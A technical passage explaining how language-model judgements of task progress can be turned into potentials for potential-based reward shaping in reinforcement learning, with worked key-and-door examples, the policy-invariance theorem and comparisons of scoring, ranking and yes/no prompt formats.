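# Turning language-model judgements of states into potential-based reward shaping

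## What potential-based shaping needs from a language model

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a task so that the agent learns it sooner, but badly chosen ones can teach it the wrong behaviour. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem by assigning each situation a number, called its potential, and basing the extra rewards on changes in that number. Engineers have usually written potentials by hand, for instance from the distance to a goal. A language model could also supply them, since it can read a description of a situation and judge how far the task has advanced. However, potential-based shaping requires one fixed number per situation, and a language model's judgements are noisy and vary from one query to the next.

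### Rewards that come only at the end

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given step onward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. An episode is one run of the task, which ends when the agent enters a terminal state.

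Many tasks give a reward only on success, so the agent receives zero reward at almost every step, which is called the sparse-reward problem. Müller and Kudenko (2026) explain in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that all attempts have the same return until the agent first reaches the goal by chance, so it cannot tell which attempts came closer. After a success, it still has to work out which of its many actions mattered. They trained simulated robot arms on sparse rewards. In runs where the agent happened to reach the goal, it soon learned the best policy, but in many others it never reached the goal and finished training with a return of zero.

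In a small example grid world, the agent has to pick up a key, open a locked door and walk to a goal square. An abstract state is a group of environment states that the designer treats as one, and this task has four: A (no key), B (key held), C (door open) and G (the goal, which is terminal). The agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching G and nothing otherwise, and γ = 0.95. Moving from one abstract state to the next would take many steps in a real grid. If each move takes a single step, the direct route A, B, C, G has a return of 0.95² = 0.9025, and an agent that waits in A forever has a return of 0.

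### The shaping term and its sum over an episode

Let Φ be a potential, read here as progress towards the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping term is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the agent trains on the task's own reward plus this term. Suppose a language model has scored the example as Φ(A) = 0.2, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(C) = 0.8, and the designer has set Φ(G) = 0 because G is terminal. Picking up the key then earns 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.275 at once, long before any reward from the goal. Dropping the key again costs 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.31.

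What makes this form special is how the terms add up. For an episode of three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum of the shaping terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Here γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in s₁, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The same holds for γ²Φ(s₂). These pairs cancel, and what remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). A sum that collapses in this way is a telescoping sum. *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on electronic design automation, carries out the same algebra for an episode of any length T, with the result

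γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the key-and-door task, the direct route collects shaping terms of 0.275, 0.26 and −0.8. Their discounted sum is 0.275 + 0.247 − 0.722 = −0.2, which is −Φ(A). An agent that picks up the key, drops it, picks it up again and only then goes to the goal also collects a discounted total of −0.2. The detour earns no extra shaping reward, and it delays the final reward by two steps, so that reward is discounted more.

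The final term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. With potentials no larger than 1 and γ = 0.95, it is below 0.006 after 100 steps, but in a short episode it can be large. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) gives a small example with three states, γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 in every state, including the terminal one. Shaping lowered the best return from 0.90 to 0.90 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, where 0.81 is the final term. The optimal policy happened to stay the same in this example, but the usual safeguard is to set the potential of terminal states to zero.

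### The theorem of 1999

With the final term gone, shaping changes the return of an episode only by −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved more generally, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that if the extra reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for any function Φ of the state, then the shaped task and the original task have the same optimal policies. This property is called policy invariance.

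They also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best. In an earlier experiment, for example, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

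The telescoping sum compares whole episodes. A second proof, which Klassen sets out step by step, works state by state and covers random transitions as well. Write Q(s, a) for the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, a standard identity that relates the value of one step to the value of the next:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the reward, E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

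Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is again a Bellman equation, with the shaped reward in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. So the optimal values of the shaped task are the original optimal values minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action in s doesn't change. Klassen adds that the values of any policy shift in the same way, so a policy that was nearly optimal before shaping is still nearly optimal after it and falls short of optimal by the same amount.

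Neither proof requires Φ to be right. Suppose the language model had scored the states in the key-and-door task in reverse, giving A 0.8, B 0.5 and C 0.2. The table shows the agent's reward for each move and the return of two plans without shaping, with the sensible scores and with the reversed scores.

| | No shaping | Φ = 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Φ = 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in A for one step | 0 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
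| A to B (pick up the key) | 0 | 0.275 | −0.325 |
| B to C (open the door) | 0 | 0.26 | −0.31 |
| C to G (reach the goal) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Return of the direct route | 0.9025 | 0.7025 | 0.1025 |
| Return of waiting in A for ever | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The direct route beats waiting by 0.9025 in every column, but the rewards for the early steps depend on the scores. With the sensible scores, the agent gains the first time it picks up the key. With the reversed scores, it loses 0.325 by picking up the key and only 0.04 by waiting, so until it has reached the goal a few times, the rewards favor waiting.

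*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps explain why the damage from a wrong potential is temporary. It shows that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial value estimates include the potential. A wrong potential is therefore equivalent to a wrong initial estimate, which experience can correct. The equivalence holds for learners that keep a table of values, but it is more of an intuition for neural networks.

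Müller and Kudenko replaced the model that judges progress with an artificial judge whose accuracy they could set, and ran each setting 20 times on one of their robot tasks, opening a door. Judges that were wrong more often than right tended to slow early learning. But the agent still learned the task when every judgement was wrong, and they report that even these runs ended up ahead of runs with no shaping, possibly because the extra rewards made the agent explore more. This benefit may be specific to the task, so it would be unwise to count on it.

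The policy-invariance theorem does not cover learning speed. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (2024), which also draws potentials from language models, notes that shaping can slow policy learning as well as accelerate it, and Hounwanou and colleagues put no limit on how much a bad potential can slow it. An agent that would have found the goal after ten million steps is of no use to someone who can run only one million. Policy invariance preserves the result that unlimited training would reach, but whether shaping is worthwhile depends on the quality of the model's judgements.

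In theory, the ideal potential for a state is its optimal value, meaning the best expected return from there on. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) showed in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that with this potential, the best action in any state has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one, so the agent can recognise a mistake as soon as it makes it. In the key-and-door task, the ideal potentials are 0.9025 for A, 0.95 for B and 1 for C. The scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are far from these values, but they still reward each step forward and penalise waiting. A language model therefore only needs to put the states in roughly the right order, with some distance between them. It doesn't need to estimate discounted returns, which it would have no good way of doing from a description alone.

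The 1999 experiments already used rough potentials of this sort. In one task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order on a grid and then reach a goal. A potential based on the number of flags collected and a crude estimate of the steps needed for the whole trip shortened learning considerably. A language model that outputs "about halfway" for the state "the agent holds the key and the door is locked" provides much the same estimate of progress, without anyone having to write the count by hand.

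### A random draw where the theorem needs a function

The theorem assumes that Φ is a function, meaning that the same state always gets the same number. But a language model samples its answers, so the same question can produce 0.5 one time and 0.6 the next. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) make use of this variation in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*. They ask a model to compare the same pair of states several times and use the share of answers favouring each state as a measure of the model's confidence. Hounwanou and colleagues, who ask for a single number between 0 and 1, acknowledge that the exact form of the prompt also affects the scores.

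The order in which a prompt presents two states can strongly affect which one the model prefers. Müller and Kudenko showed a vision-language model pairs of images from four robot tasks and asked which was closer to the goal. They presented every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the second image about half the time. The model, which was fairly small at 16 billion parameters, chose it 81 to 94 per cent of the time. Larger models may well do better, but the bias is easy to miss if each pair is shown in only one order.

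To see what such variation does to shaping, go back to the telescoping sum. Each intermediate state enters it twice, on arrival and on departure. Suppose the program queries the model afresh each time, and call the arrival score u and the departure score v. Leaving aside the final term, the sum is now

−v₀ + γ(u₁ − v₁) + γ²(u₂ − v₂) + …

and the brackets are no longer zero. If the errors are independent and average out to nothing, so do the brackets, and the ranking of policies survives on average. The price is noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in each score and γ = 0.95, the brackets add a standard deviation of about 0.43 to the return of a long episode, in a task where the best plan and the worst differ by 0.90.

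Systematic errors are worse. Suppose the prompt shows the states before and after a move side by side, and the model scores the second state 0.1 higher than it would if that state were shown first. An agent that waits in A forever collects this 0.1 at every step, which comes to 1.9 after discounting. The direct route to the goal earns 0.9025 from the task and about 0.19 from the bias, or 1.09 in all. Both plans also lose the same v₀, so waiting is now the optimal policy. In this task, any bias above 1/19 (about 0.053) has this effect, which is a small error on a scale from 0 to 1.

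A repeatable model can cause the same problem if the question changes between arrival and departure. In the algorithm of Hounwanou and colleagues, the model scores progress towards the current subgoal, such as picking up the key, and moves on to the next subgoal when the agent completes one. On arrival in B, the score for "pick up the key" might be 1. On departure, the subgoal is "open the door", and the score for the same state might be 0.2. The two scores no longer cancel, and the agent keeps a bonus of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 for completing the subgoal. Their invariance proof misses this because it treats the terms as telescoping even where the subgoal changes. The bonus is harmless if the subgoal lies on the best route, but otherwise the agent may earn more by taking a detour. In their test of a planner on 20 grid tasks, the average plan contained 5.3 subgoals that matched nothing in the reference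 solution. Asking the model about the whole task every time removes the problem.

The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed throughout learning, a point Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Later work extends the guarantee to potentials that change over time. In practice, a designer therefore has to turn the language model's varying answers into one number per state before using it in training.

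To turn a language model's judgements into a potential Φ, the designer first chooses which states to ask about and writes a caption describing each one to the model. The model then judges progress by scoring a state, ranking two states or placing a state on a list of milestones. The designer combines repeated answers into one number per state, puts the numbers on a suitable scale with terminal states at zero, and stores them in a cache, a table that the program consults instead of querying the model again. If there are too many states for a table, a small neural network trained on the answers can replace it. Finally, the program adds the difference γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Adding the score itself would let an agent collect reward repeatedly by staying in a high-scoring state.

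## Choosing the states to ask about

Even the small key-and-door task has far more states than anyone would want to describe to a language model. On an 8-by-8 grid, the agent can stand on any of 64 squares and face four ways, the key can lie on any square or be in the agent's hand, and the door is locked or open. That makes 64 × 4 × 65 × 2 = 33,280 states. A robot arm has infinitely many states because its joint angles vary continuously.

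Besides limiting the number of queries, it makes sense to ask about states whose true progress differs by more than the noise in the model's scores. Suppose the agent needs 15 steps to reach the key, and its true progress rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.5 on the way, by 0.02 per step. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, they will put two neighbouring squares in the right order only about 56 per cent of the time. They will order A (no key) and B (key held), which are 0.3 apart, correctly 98 per cent of the time.

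### One number per group

The designer therefore writes a mapping α from each environment state s to an abstract state α(s), and asks the model to judge only the abstract states. If φ is the score of an abstract state, the potential is Φ(s) = φ(α(s)). Φ is still a function of the environment state, so policy invariance holds however coarsely α groups the states. The agent still observes the full environment state and uses it to choose actions, and only the shaping reward does not depend on differences between states in the same group.

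The price is a lack of guidance inside each group. When s and s′ belong to the same group, the shaping term is

γφ − φ = −(1 − γ)φ

In B, with a score of 0.5 and γ = 0.95, this is a penalty of 0.025 per step, whichever way the agent moves. An agent that has just picked up the key gets no information from the shaping about where the door is, so it has to find the door by exploring.

The agent gains nothing by retreating to a worse group, even though the penalty per step for waiting is higher in the better groups (0.04 in C, where the door is open, against 0.01 in A). The shaping terms telescope, so waiting in C forever and going back to wait in B both give a total penalty of 0.8.

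Smaller groups give more guidance. The designer could split B into "key held, far from the door" and "key held, next to the door". Each split needs a program that can recognise the new group, and a difference in progress that the model can judge reliably.

### What goes into a caption

The model receives only a caption of each state, usually produced by a program that fills in a template written by an engineer. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, Lin and colleagues use captions such as "The pole leans to the right by 0.6 radians with a leftward velocity." These give an angle and a direction of movement but leave out the speed and the cart's position. The model cannot distinguish between states with the same caption, so a caption template groups states even if its designer didn't intend it to.

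A template that omits a detail can remove guidance where the agent needs it. Suppose the template in the key-and-door task mentions the key but not the door. B and C then share the caption "The agent holds the key" and the score 0.5, so the shaping reward for opening the door is −0.025 instead of 0.26. The best policy stays the same, provided the program stores one score per caption, but shaping no longer helps the agent with the door. To detect this, the designer can group the states from a few successful episodes by caption and compare how many steps each had left to the goal. A wide spread under one caption suggests that the template is missing something. A template that prints every coordinate includes too much detail, which produces thousands of different captions and brings back the noise between neighbouring squares.

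Müller and Kudenko show the model images instead of captions because, they argue, translating low-level states into text takes a lot of manual work and is hard to do well. Images also leave things out, and they acknowledge that some comparisons may be impossible to judge correctly from a flat picture taken by a fixed camera. Some writing was still necessary in a simulated kitchen, where they had to add to the goal description that the light switch was on a panel above the stove.

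A caption may also include something that is not part of the environment state, such as "The agent has been looking for the key for 40 steps". The same position can then get different scores at different times, so the potential is a function of both the environment state and the time. Hounwanou and colleagues similarly define a larger task whose states pair an environment state with the current subgoal, and they give both to the agent's policy. The theorem applies to this larger task as long as each pair has the same score when the agent enters it as when the agent leaves it.

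If the caption includes information that is missing from the agent's observations, the shaping terms still cancel over an episode, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But the agent receives different rewards for moves that look the same to it, and this noise slows learning. The designer can either remove the information from the caption or add it to the agent's observations.

### Letting the model order the subgoals

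With four abstract states, a designer can write the list by hand. For a larger task, a language model can group the states and order the groups once, before training starts. Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *STO-RL* for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. They gave the model a description of the task and the map, and asked for an ordered list of subgoals with the states that belong to each. This list gives every state a progress index k, from 1 for the first subgoal to K for the last.

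They turn the index into a potential that also depends on the time step t and the maximum episode length T:

Φ(s, t) = −(t/T) · (1/k)

Gu and colleagues use T = 100 and γ = 0.991 for their two grid tasks. With these values, an agent in group 1 at step 10 has a potential of −0.1. If its next move leads into group 2, the shaping term is 0.991 × (−0.055) + 0.1 = 0.045. If it stays in group 1, the term is −0.009. Without the factor t/T, the potential would be −1/k, which is negative and constant within a group, so the penalty for staying would become a reward of (1 − γ)/k per step. They prove that with the factor, and with γ above (T − 1)/T, every step that makes no progress has a negative shaping term.

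This potential isn't zero when an episode ends. A failed episode that runs the full 100 steps has a total shaping reward of about −0.40 if it ends in group 1 and −0.13 if it ends in group 3, although the task gives no reward for either. In their deterministic mazes, the shortest route to the goal is still the best plan. In a task with random events, the difference could change whether a safe route or a risky one is better. The potential also depends on time, which is not among the network inputs they list for the grid tasks (state, action and subgoal).

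On the two grid tasks, all four methods reached the goal every time by the shortest path, though the shaped agent needed fewer training iterations. The harder tests were two mazes in which the agent pushes a ball with continuous forces. The table shows the results over 100 trials, after training on 1,000 recorded episodes per maze.

| | Success, U-shaped maze | Success, medium maze | Average steps, medium maze |
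|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes | 0.49 | 0.51 | 415 |
| Implicit Q-learning, no shaping | 0.24 | 0.17 | 468 |
| Hierarchical implicit Q-learning | 0.47 | 0.38 | 417 |
| Imitation of recorded actions, with the model's subgoals | 0.21 | 0.58 | 407 |
| Implicit Q-learning with shaping (STO-RL) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 381 |

STO-RL is implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm, with the shaped reward. The second and last rows therefore show that shaping raised the success rate by 0.44 in one maze and 0.38 in the other. The evidence that STO-RL outperforms imitation in the medium maze is weaker, because 100 trials are too few to distinguish success rates of 0.55 and 0.58, and the step counts vary by around 100 from trial to trial.

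The longer version of the paper, *STO-RL* (2026), prints the prompts and the model's answers, which show that the groups were rough. In one grid task, the agent has to walk along a cliff without falling off. The model put 35 of the 38 safe squares into a single group, so the index doesn't help guide the agent for most of the walk. It also listed one square under two subgoals, although the prompt told it to assign each state to only one. A program should check that every state appears exactly once, because otherwise the potential isn't a well-defined function.

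In the medium maze, two of the four language models that Gu and colleagues tried listed a dead end as a subgoal. The agent then gets a positive shaping term for entering the dead end but, as with any detour, loses it on the way out. Even with these faulty lists, success rates stayed competitive. *STO-RL* has no step that corrects a wrong subgoal, which the paper names as a limitation.

An earlier study helps explain why coarse subgoals tolerate errors so well. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) asked language models to solve a simplified version of a task and built the potential from the resulting plan. One simplification removed the randomness but kept every small action, such as "turn left" and "move forward", and the potential marked the state–action pairs that appeared in the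 plan. The other kept only large steps, such as "pick up the key" and "open the door", and the potential counted how many of the plan's subgoals a state satisfied. This second version needs a function that identifies which subgoals hold in any given state, and they assumed one was available.

The models of 2024 were poor at planning in small actions. When four models were each asked for a whole plan at once on three small grid tasks, only two of the twelve combinations produced a valid plan. Bhambri and colleagues then added a verifier, a program that rejects impossible actions and prompts the model again, but still only one of the four models solved the grid with a key and a door. Current models would probably do much better. With large steps, some models wrote complete plans unaided, and the verifier did not always help. In a household task with five subgoals, it lowered the share of subgoals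 that Claude Haiku reached from 100% to 47%, perhaps because the model planned better when it could write the whole plan at once.

Incomplete plans helped the reinforcement learning agent when they were made of large steps, even if they covered only one subgoal out of four or five, but not when they were made of small actions. A likely reason is that a fragment of a detailed plan marks a few exact situations that the agent may seldom meet, whereas a subgoal such as "holds the key" is true or false in every state. Complete plans worked best in both cases.

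### Sampling states from the environment

If a task has no stages that a program can recognise, the designer can sample states from the environment, ask the model to rank them in pairs and fit a scoring function to the answers.

Lin and colleagues sampled pairs of consecutive states, with 2,500 to 6,000 pairs for each of three grid tasks and 1,000 for each of three simulated control tasks. The shaping term always compares consecutive states, so it needs exactly these comparisons. They are also the hardest to judge, because so little changes in one step. In a grid with one locked door, GPT-4 ranked 98 per cent of such pairs correctly, but the much smaller Llama-3 8B ranked only 54 per cent correctly. Another drawback is that states far apart are connected only through long chains of answers. Sampling this way also assumes that a program can draw pairs from anywhere in the environment, which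 Lin and colleagues note is true of most simulators but not of the real world.

Müller and Kudenko instead sample states from the agent's own experience. The agent first explores without guidance, and the program saves the images the agent sees. The program then draws random pairs from all the saved images and keeps drawing new pairs as the agent explores further. Many of the pairs are far apart in the task, which should make them easier to rank, and the program doesn't query the model about states that the agent never reaches.

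The weakness of this scheme is that it covers only states the agent has already reached. Until the agent has opened the drawer, no image shows an open drawer, and the scoring function has to extrapolate to the states that matter most. Even afterwards, such images may seldom be sampled. If 1 per cent of the saved images show the drawer open, a batch of 20 pairs has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. A designer could compensate by drawing recent or unusual images more often. It's also worth testing the model on images from the agent's early exploration, because Müller and Kudenko measured accuracy on images from expert runs, which cover the whole task evenly, and an untrained agent's images may be harder or easier to rank.

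When a program can recognise the stages of a task, listing or ordering them is simpler than sampling, because the designer can read every group and correct it by hand. Sampling suits tasks such as robot manipulation, where progress is continuous and has no natural stages.

### States the agent cannot see

All of these schemes assume that the program knows which state the agent is in, but a robot's camera may not show clearly whether the gripper holds the key. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) deals with this kind of uncertainty, though without a language model. A reward machine is a small diagram of a task's stages, with arrows for the events that lead from one to the next, and it serves as the agent's memory. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office, and its position on the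 grid doesn't reveal whether it already has the coffee.

Their sensors sometimes report events that did not happen and miss events that did. Even a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time can leave a lot of doubt. Only two of the 108 squares in their example have coffee, so false alarms are common compared with real finds, and after one detection the probability that the agent has found coffee is only 0.65. The program therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each stage, and updates it after every step. The potential of a belief b is the average of the stages' potentials, weighted by their probabilities:

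Φ(b) = Σ b(u)Φ(u)

where u runs over the stages. In the key-and-door task, suppose a camera suggests with probability 0.65 that the agent has picked up the key. The potential is 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.395, and the shaping term for moving there from certainty in A is 0.95 × 0.395 − 0.2 = 0.175. If the next image confirms the key, the agent earns another 0.08. If it was a false alarm, the agent loses 0.205.

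The new belief depends only on the old belief and the latest sensor reading, so the environment state and the belief together act as the state of a larger task. The shaping terms therefore cancel as before. When a potential is defined on a larger state, the agent should see all of that state, and Parac and colleagues give the belief to the policy network as an input. On the coffee task, agents with this shaping learned faster than agents without it but reached similar final performance.

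A simpler approach is to treat any event above a fixed probability as certain. In a test with sensors that were right 80 per cent of the time, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well. A cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event, and the system couldn't learn the reward machine. Averaging potentials over beliefs needs no cut-off, but the average is sensitive to extreme potentials. Parac and colleagues give the stage for unrecoverable failure a potential of minus infinity in principle and a very large negative number in practice. If that number were −1,000, a 1 per cent chance of failure would lower the potential by about 10, while their other stages differ by only a few points. Using scores between 0 and 1 avoids this problem.

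A designer who gets the scores from a language model should ask it to score each stage as if the agent were known to be there, then have the program average the scores according to the agent's beliefs. The key-and-door task then still needs only a few stage scores, however many different beliefs the agent passes through.

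## Asking for scores, rankings or milestones

Once each abstract state has a caption, the designer has to choose what to ask the language model. The model can score a state, answer a yes-or-no question about it, pick the more advanced of two states, or place a state on a list of milestones. It can also write a program that computes progress, and then training needs no further answers from the model. Any of these can be used to build a potential, but they lose different information and fail in different ways.

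### A score from 0 to 1

The most direct question asks for the potential itself. For state B, in which the agent holds the key, the prompt could be:

> Task: pick up the key, open the locked door and walk to the goal square. State: the agent holds the key and the door is locked. How far has the task advanced, from 0 (nothing achieved) to 1 (goal reached)? Answer with one number.

Scores give distances between states as well as an order. If B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.8, the potential rises by 0.3 when the door opens. But the prompt defines only the two ends of the scale, so the distances are less reliable than the order.

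Models also tend to reuse a few scores, which limits how much a finer scale helps. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score the quality of texts from 1 to 9, using pairs in which one text was known to be better. The most likely score was the same for both texts in 17 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o and 35 per cent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale from 1 to 99, Llama's ties fell to 24 per cent, but GPT-4o's rose to 20 per cent.

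For shaping, a near-tie is almost as bad as a tie. With γ = 0.95, a move has a positive shaping term only if the new score is at least 5.3 per cent higher than the old one. If the model scores B at 0.80 and C at 0.83, the agent loses 0.012 by opening the door. With the scores of 0.5 and 0.8, it would have gained 0.26. Opening the door still loses less than waiting, but the shaping now favours it only slightly.

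The answer may also be malformed, such as "roughly 50–60%" or a paragraph with three numbers in it. The program should accept only a single number in the right range and otherwise repeat the query. It should not replace a failed answer with 0, because if B got 0 and A kept its 0.2, the agent would receive a shaping reward of −0.2 for picking up the key.

No score range seems to work best everywhere. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the best range varied across models and datasets. It takes little effort to try two or three ranges on a handful of states whose order is obvious and keep the one that separates them most clearly.

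### One answer or the expected score

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. For each token it computes a probability for every possible choice, and the program then usually samples one. A single sampled score therefore discards most of what the model computed. If the model's interface reveals the probabilities, the program can take the expected score instead:

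expected score = Σ k · p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of the score k. This is easiest when each score is a single token, so the prompt should ask for a whole number from 0 to 9 and the program should divide the result by 9. With an answer like "0.55", the first token is "0" for nearly every state, and its probability is no use.

Suppose the model has these probabilities for the two middle states of the key-and-door task:

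| | Score 4 | Score 5 | Score 6 | Score 7 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (key held) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 5 | 5.10 |
| C (door open) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 5 | 5.75 |

Always taking the most likely score gives the two states the same score, so the shaping term for opening the door is −0.028. Sampling gives B a 4 on one query and a 6 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The expected scores separate the two states, and the shaping term for opening the door is 0.040. Expected scores are also the same each time the program sends the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences in how the model runs.

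So the expected score is steadier than a sampled one by construction. Recent tests suggest that it's also more accurate than the most likely score. Wang and colleagues compared the two in 120 combinations of model, question format and dataset, and the expected score did better in 92. When Llama 3.1 8B scored texts one at a time without writing out any reasoning, using the expected score raised accuracy from 72.2 to 79.3 per cent. Among pairs that the most likely score left tied, the expected score picked the better text about 70 per cent of the time, so the probabilities held information that the most likely score had lost. Liu and colleagues likewise report that scoring from the full distribution usually beats decoding a single answer. These results concern judgements of text, and results for judgements of progress in a task may differ somewhat.

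Asking the model to reason before it answers reduces the benefit. In tests by Wang and colleagues, reasoning shrank the average spread of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of these narrower spreads depends on one sampled line of reasoning, and another sample could lead to a different score, so the smaller spread does not mean the scores are more consistent. When they used expected scores, accuracy was better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. A designer who still wants reasoning, for instance because the captions are long, has to average the scores over several samples of it.

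Using the expected score removes only sampling noise. If a change in wording shifts probability towards higher scores, the expected score rises too.

### Yes or no

A yes/no question leaves the model the least room for malformed answers:

> Task: pick up the key, open the locked door and walk to the goal square. State: the agent holds the key and the door is locked. Is the task complete? Answer yes or no.

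This question is useless for shaping if it is asked about the whole task and the program keeps only the label. The correct answer is "no" for A, B and C and "yes" for G, which is the same information the sparse reward gives. The potential is zero for A, B and C because the answer is "no", and zero for G because G is terminal, so the shaping term is always zero.

Two changes make the format useful. One is to ask about each stage ("Does the agent hold the key?", "Is the door open?") and count the yeses, which gives A, B and C the values 0, 1 and 2. A simulator can often answer these factual questions without a language model, but their wording has to match whatever does the checking. When Hounwanou and colleagues ran their system on a 6-by-6 grid with a key and a door, the model's subgoals did not fit the vocabulary of the completion check. A subgoal outside that vocabulary never counts as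 complete, even if the agent has achieved it.

The other is to keep the question about the whole task but read the probability of the answer. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) did this with videos of robots in *TOPReward*. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing a given task, and the score is the log probability that the next token is "True". They scored longer and longer portions of each video and measured how well the scores followed time order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They compared this with GVL, an earlier method that shows the model shuffled frames and asks it to write a progress number for each.

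On 497 successful episodes from 113 manipulation tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.94 with the probability of "True" and 0.32 with written numbers. Molmo2-8B, another open model, scored 0.62 with the first method and about zero with the second. Chen and colleagues argue that the smaller models understand the videos well enough but are poor at producing long lists of well-formatted numbers. The two methods also differ in whether the frames appear in order, so the form of the answer may not explain the whole gap.

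Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, doing better with written numbers (0.57) than with the probability of "True" (0.43) on a different collection of robot videos. Its interface wraps every prompt in a chat format, and Chen and colleagues found that such formatting could considerably weaken their method on open models too. A designer who relies on token probabilities should therefore check them on the same interface they will use to build the potential.

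These scores are logarithms of probabilities, so they run from minus infinity to 0. For their progress curves, Chen and colleagues rescale them so that the lowest score in each episode becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This works for a graph but not for a potential, because the same state would get different numbers in different episodes, and the program could compute the number only after the episode had ended. A potential needs one fixed rescaling for all episodes.

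### Which of two states is further along

A pairwise ranking avoids numbers altogether:

> Task: pick up the key, open the locked door and walk to the goal square. State 1: the agent holds the key and the door is locked. State 2: the door is open and the agent has not reached the goal. Which state is further along? Answer 1, 2 or "no preference".

The answers put the states in order but don't give the distances between them. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for A, B and C produce the same three rankings as scores of 0.2, 0.21 and 0.8, but with the second set the agent earns almost no shaping reward for picking up the key. The designer has to get the spacing another way, for example from how often repeated answers agree.

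Without the "no preference" option, the model has to choose even when two states are equally advanced, such as two squares the same distance from the key. Its choice then depends on incidental wording, or on the tendency to prefer whichever state comes second, which Müller and Kudenko found in their vision-language model. The option avoids these arbitrary choices, but a cautious model may use it too often, even when one state is more advanced.

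In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) state that models can usually compare alternatives more reliably than assign absolute scores. The tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that this depends on the model. On one collection of text pairs, GPT-4o reached 90.5 per cent accuracy by ranking and 88.0 per cent by scoring each text separately. Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate with separate scores, at 79.3 per cent compared with 74.2 per cent for its best ranking method.

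The survey also covers models that judge a single move and output the change in progress. These changes come from a potential only if they cancel around every loop. If a model rates picking up the key as +0.3 and dropping it as −0.2, and these ratings are used as shaping terms, the agent gains reward by repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it.

The broadest comparison of formats in reinforcement learning comes from Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. They trained agents on rewards from a language model alone, without any reward from the environment, and obtained those rewards in four ways:

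- The model wrote a score from 0 to 5 for each observation.
- The model compared two observations, with "no preference" allowed, and a network trained on these answers supplied the reward. An answer of "no preference" counted as half a vote for each side.
- The model wrote code that computed the reward.
- A program measured how similar the observation was to a description of the goal, using numerical representations (embeddings) of both.

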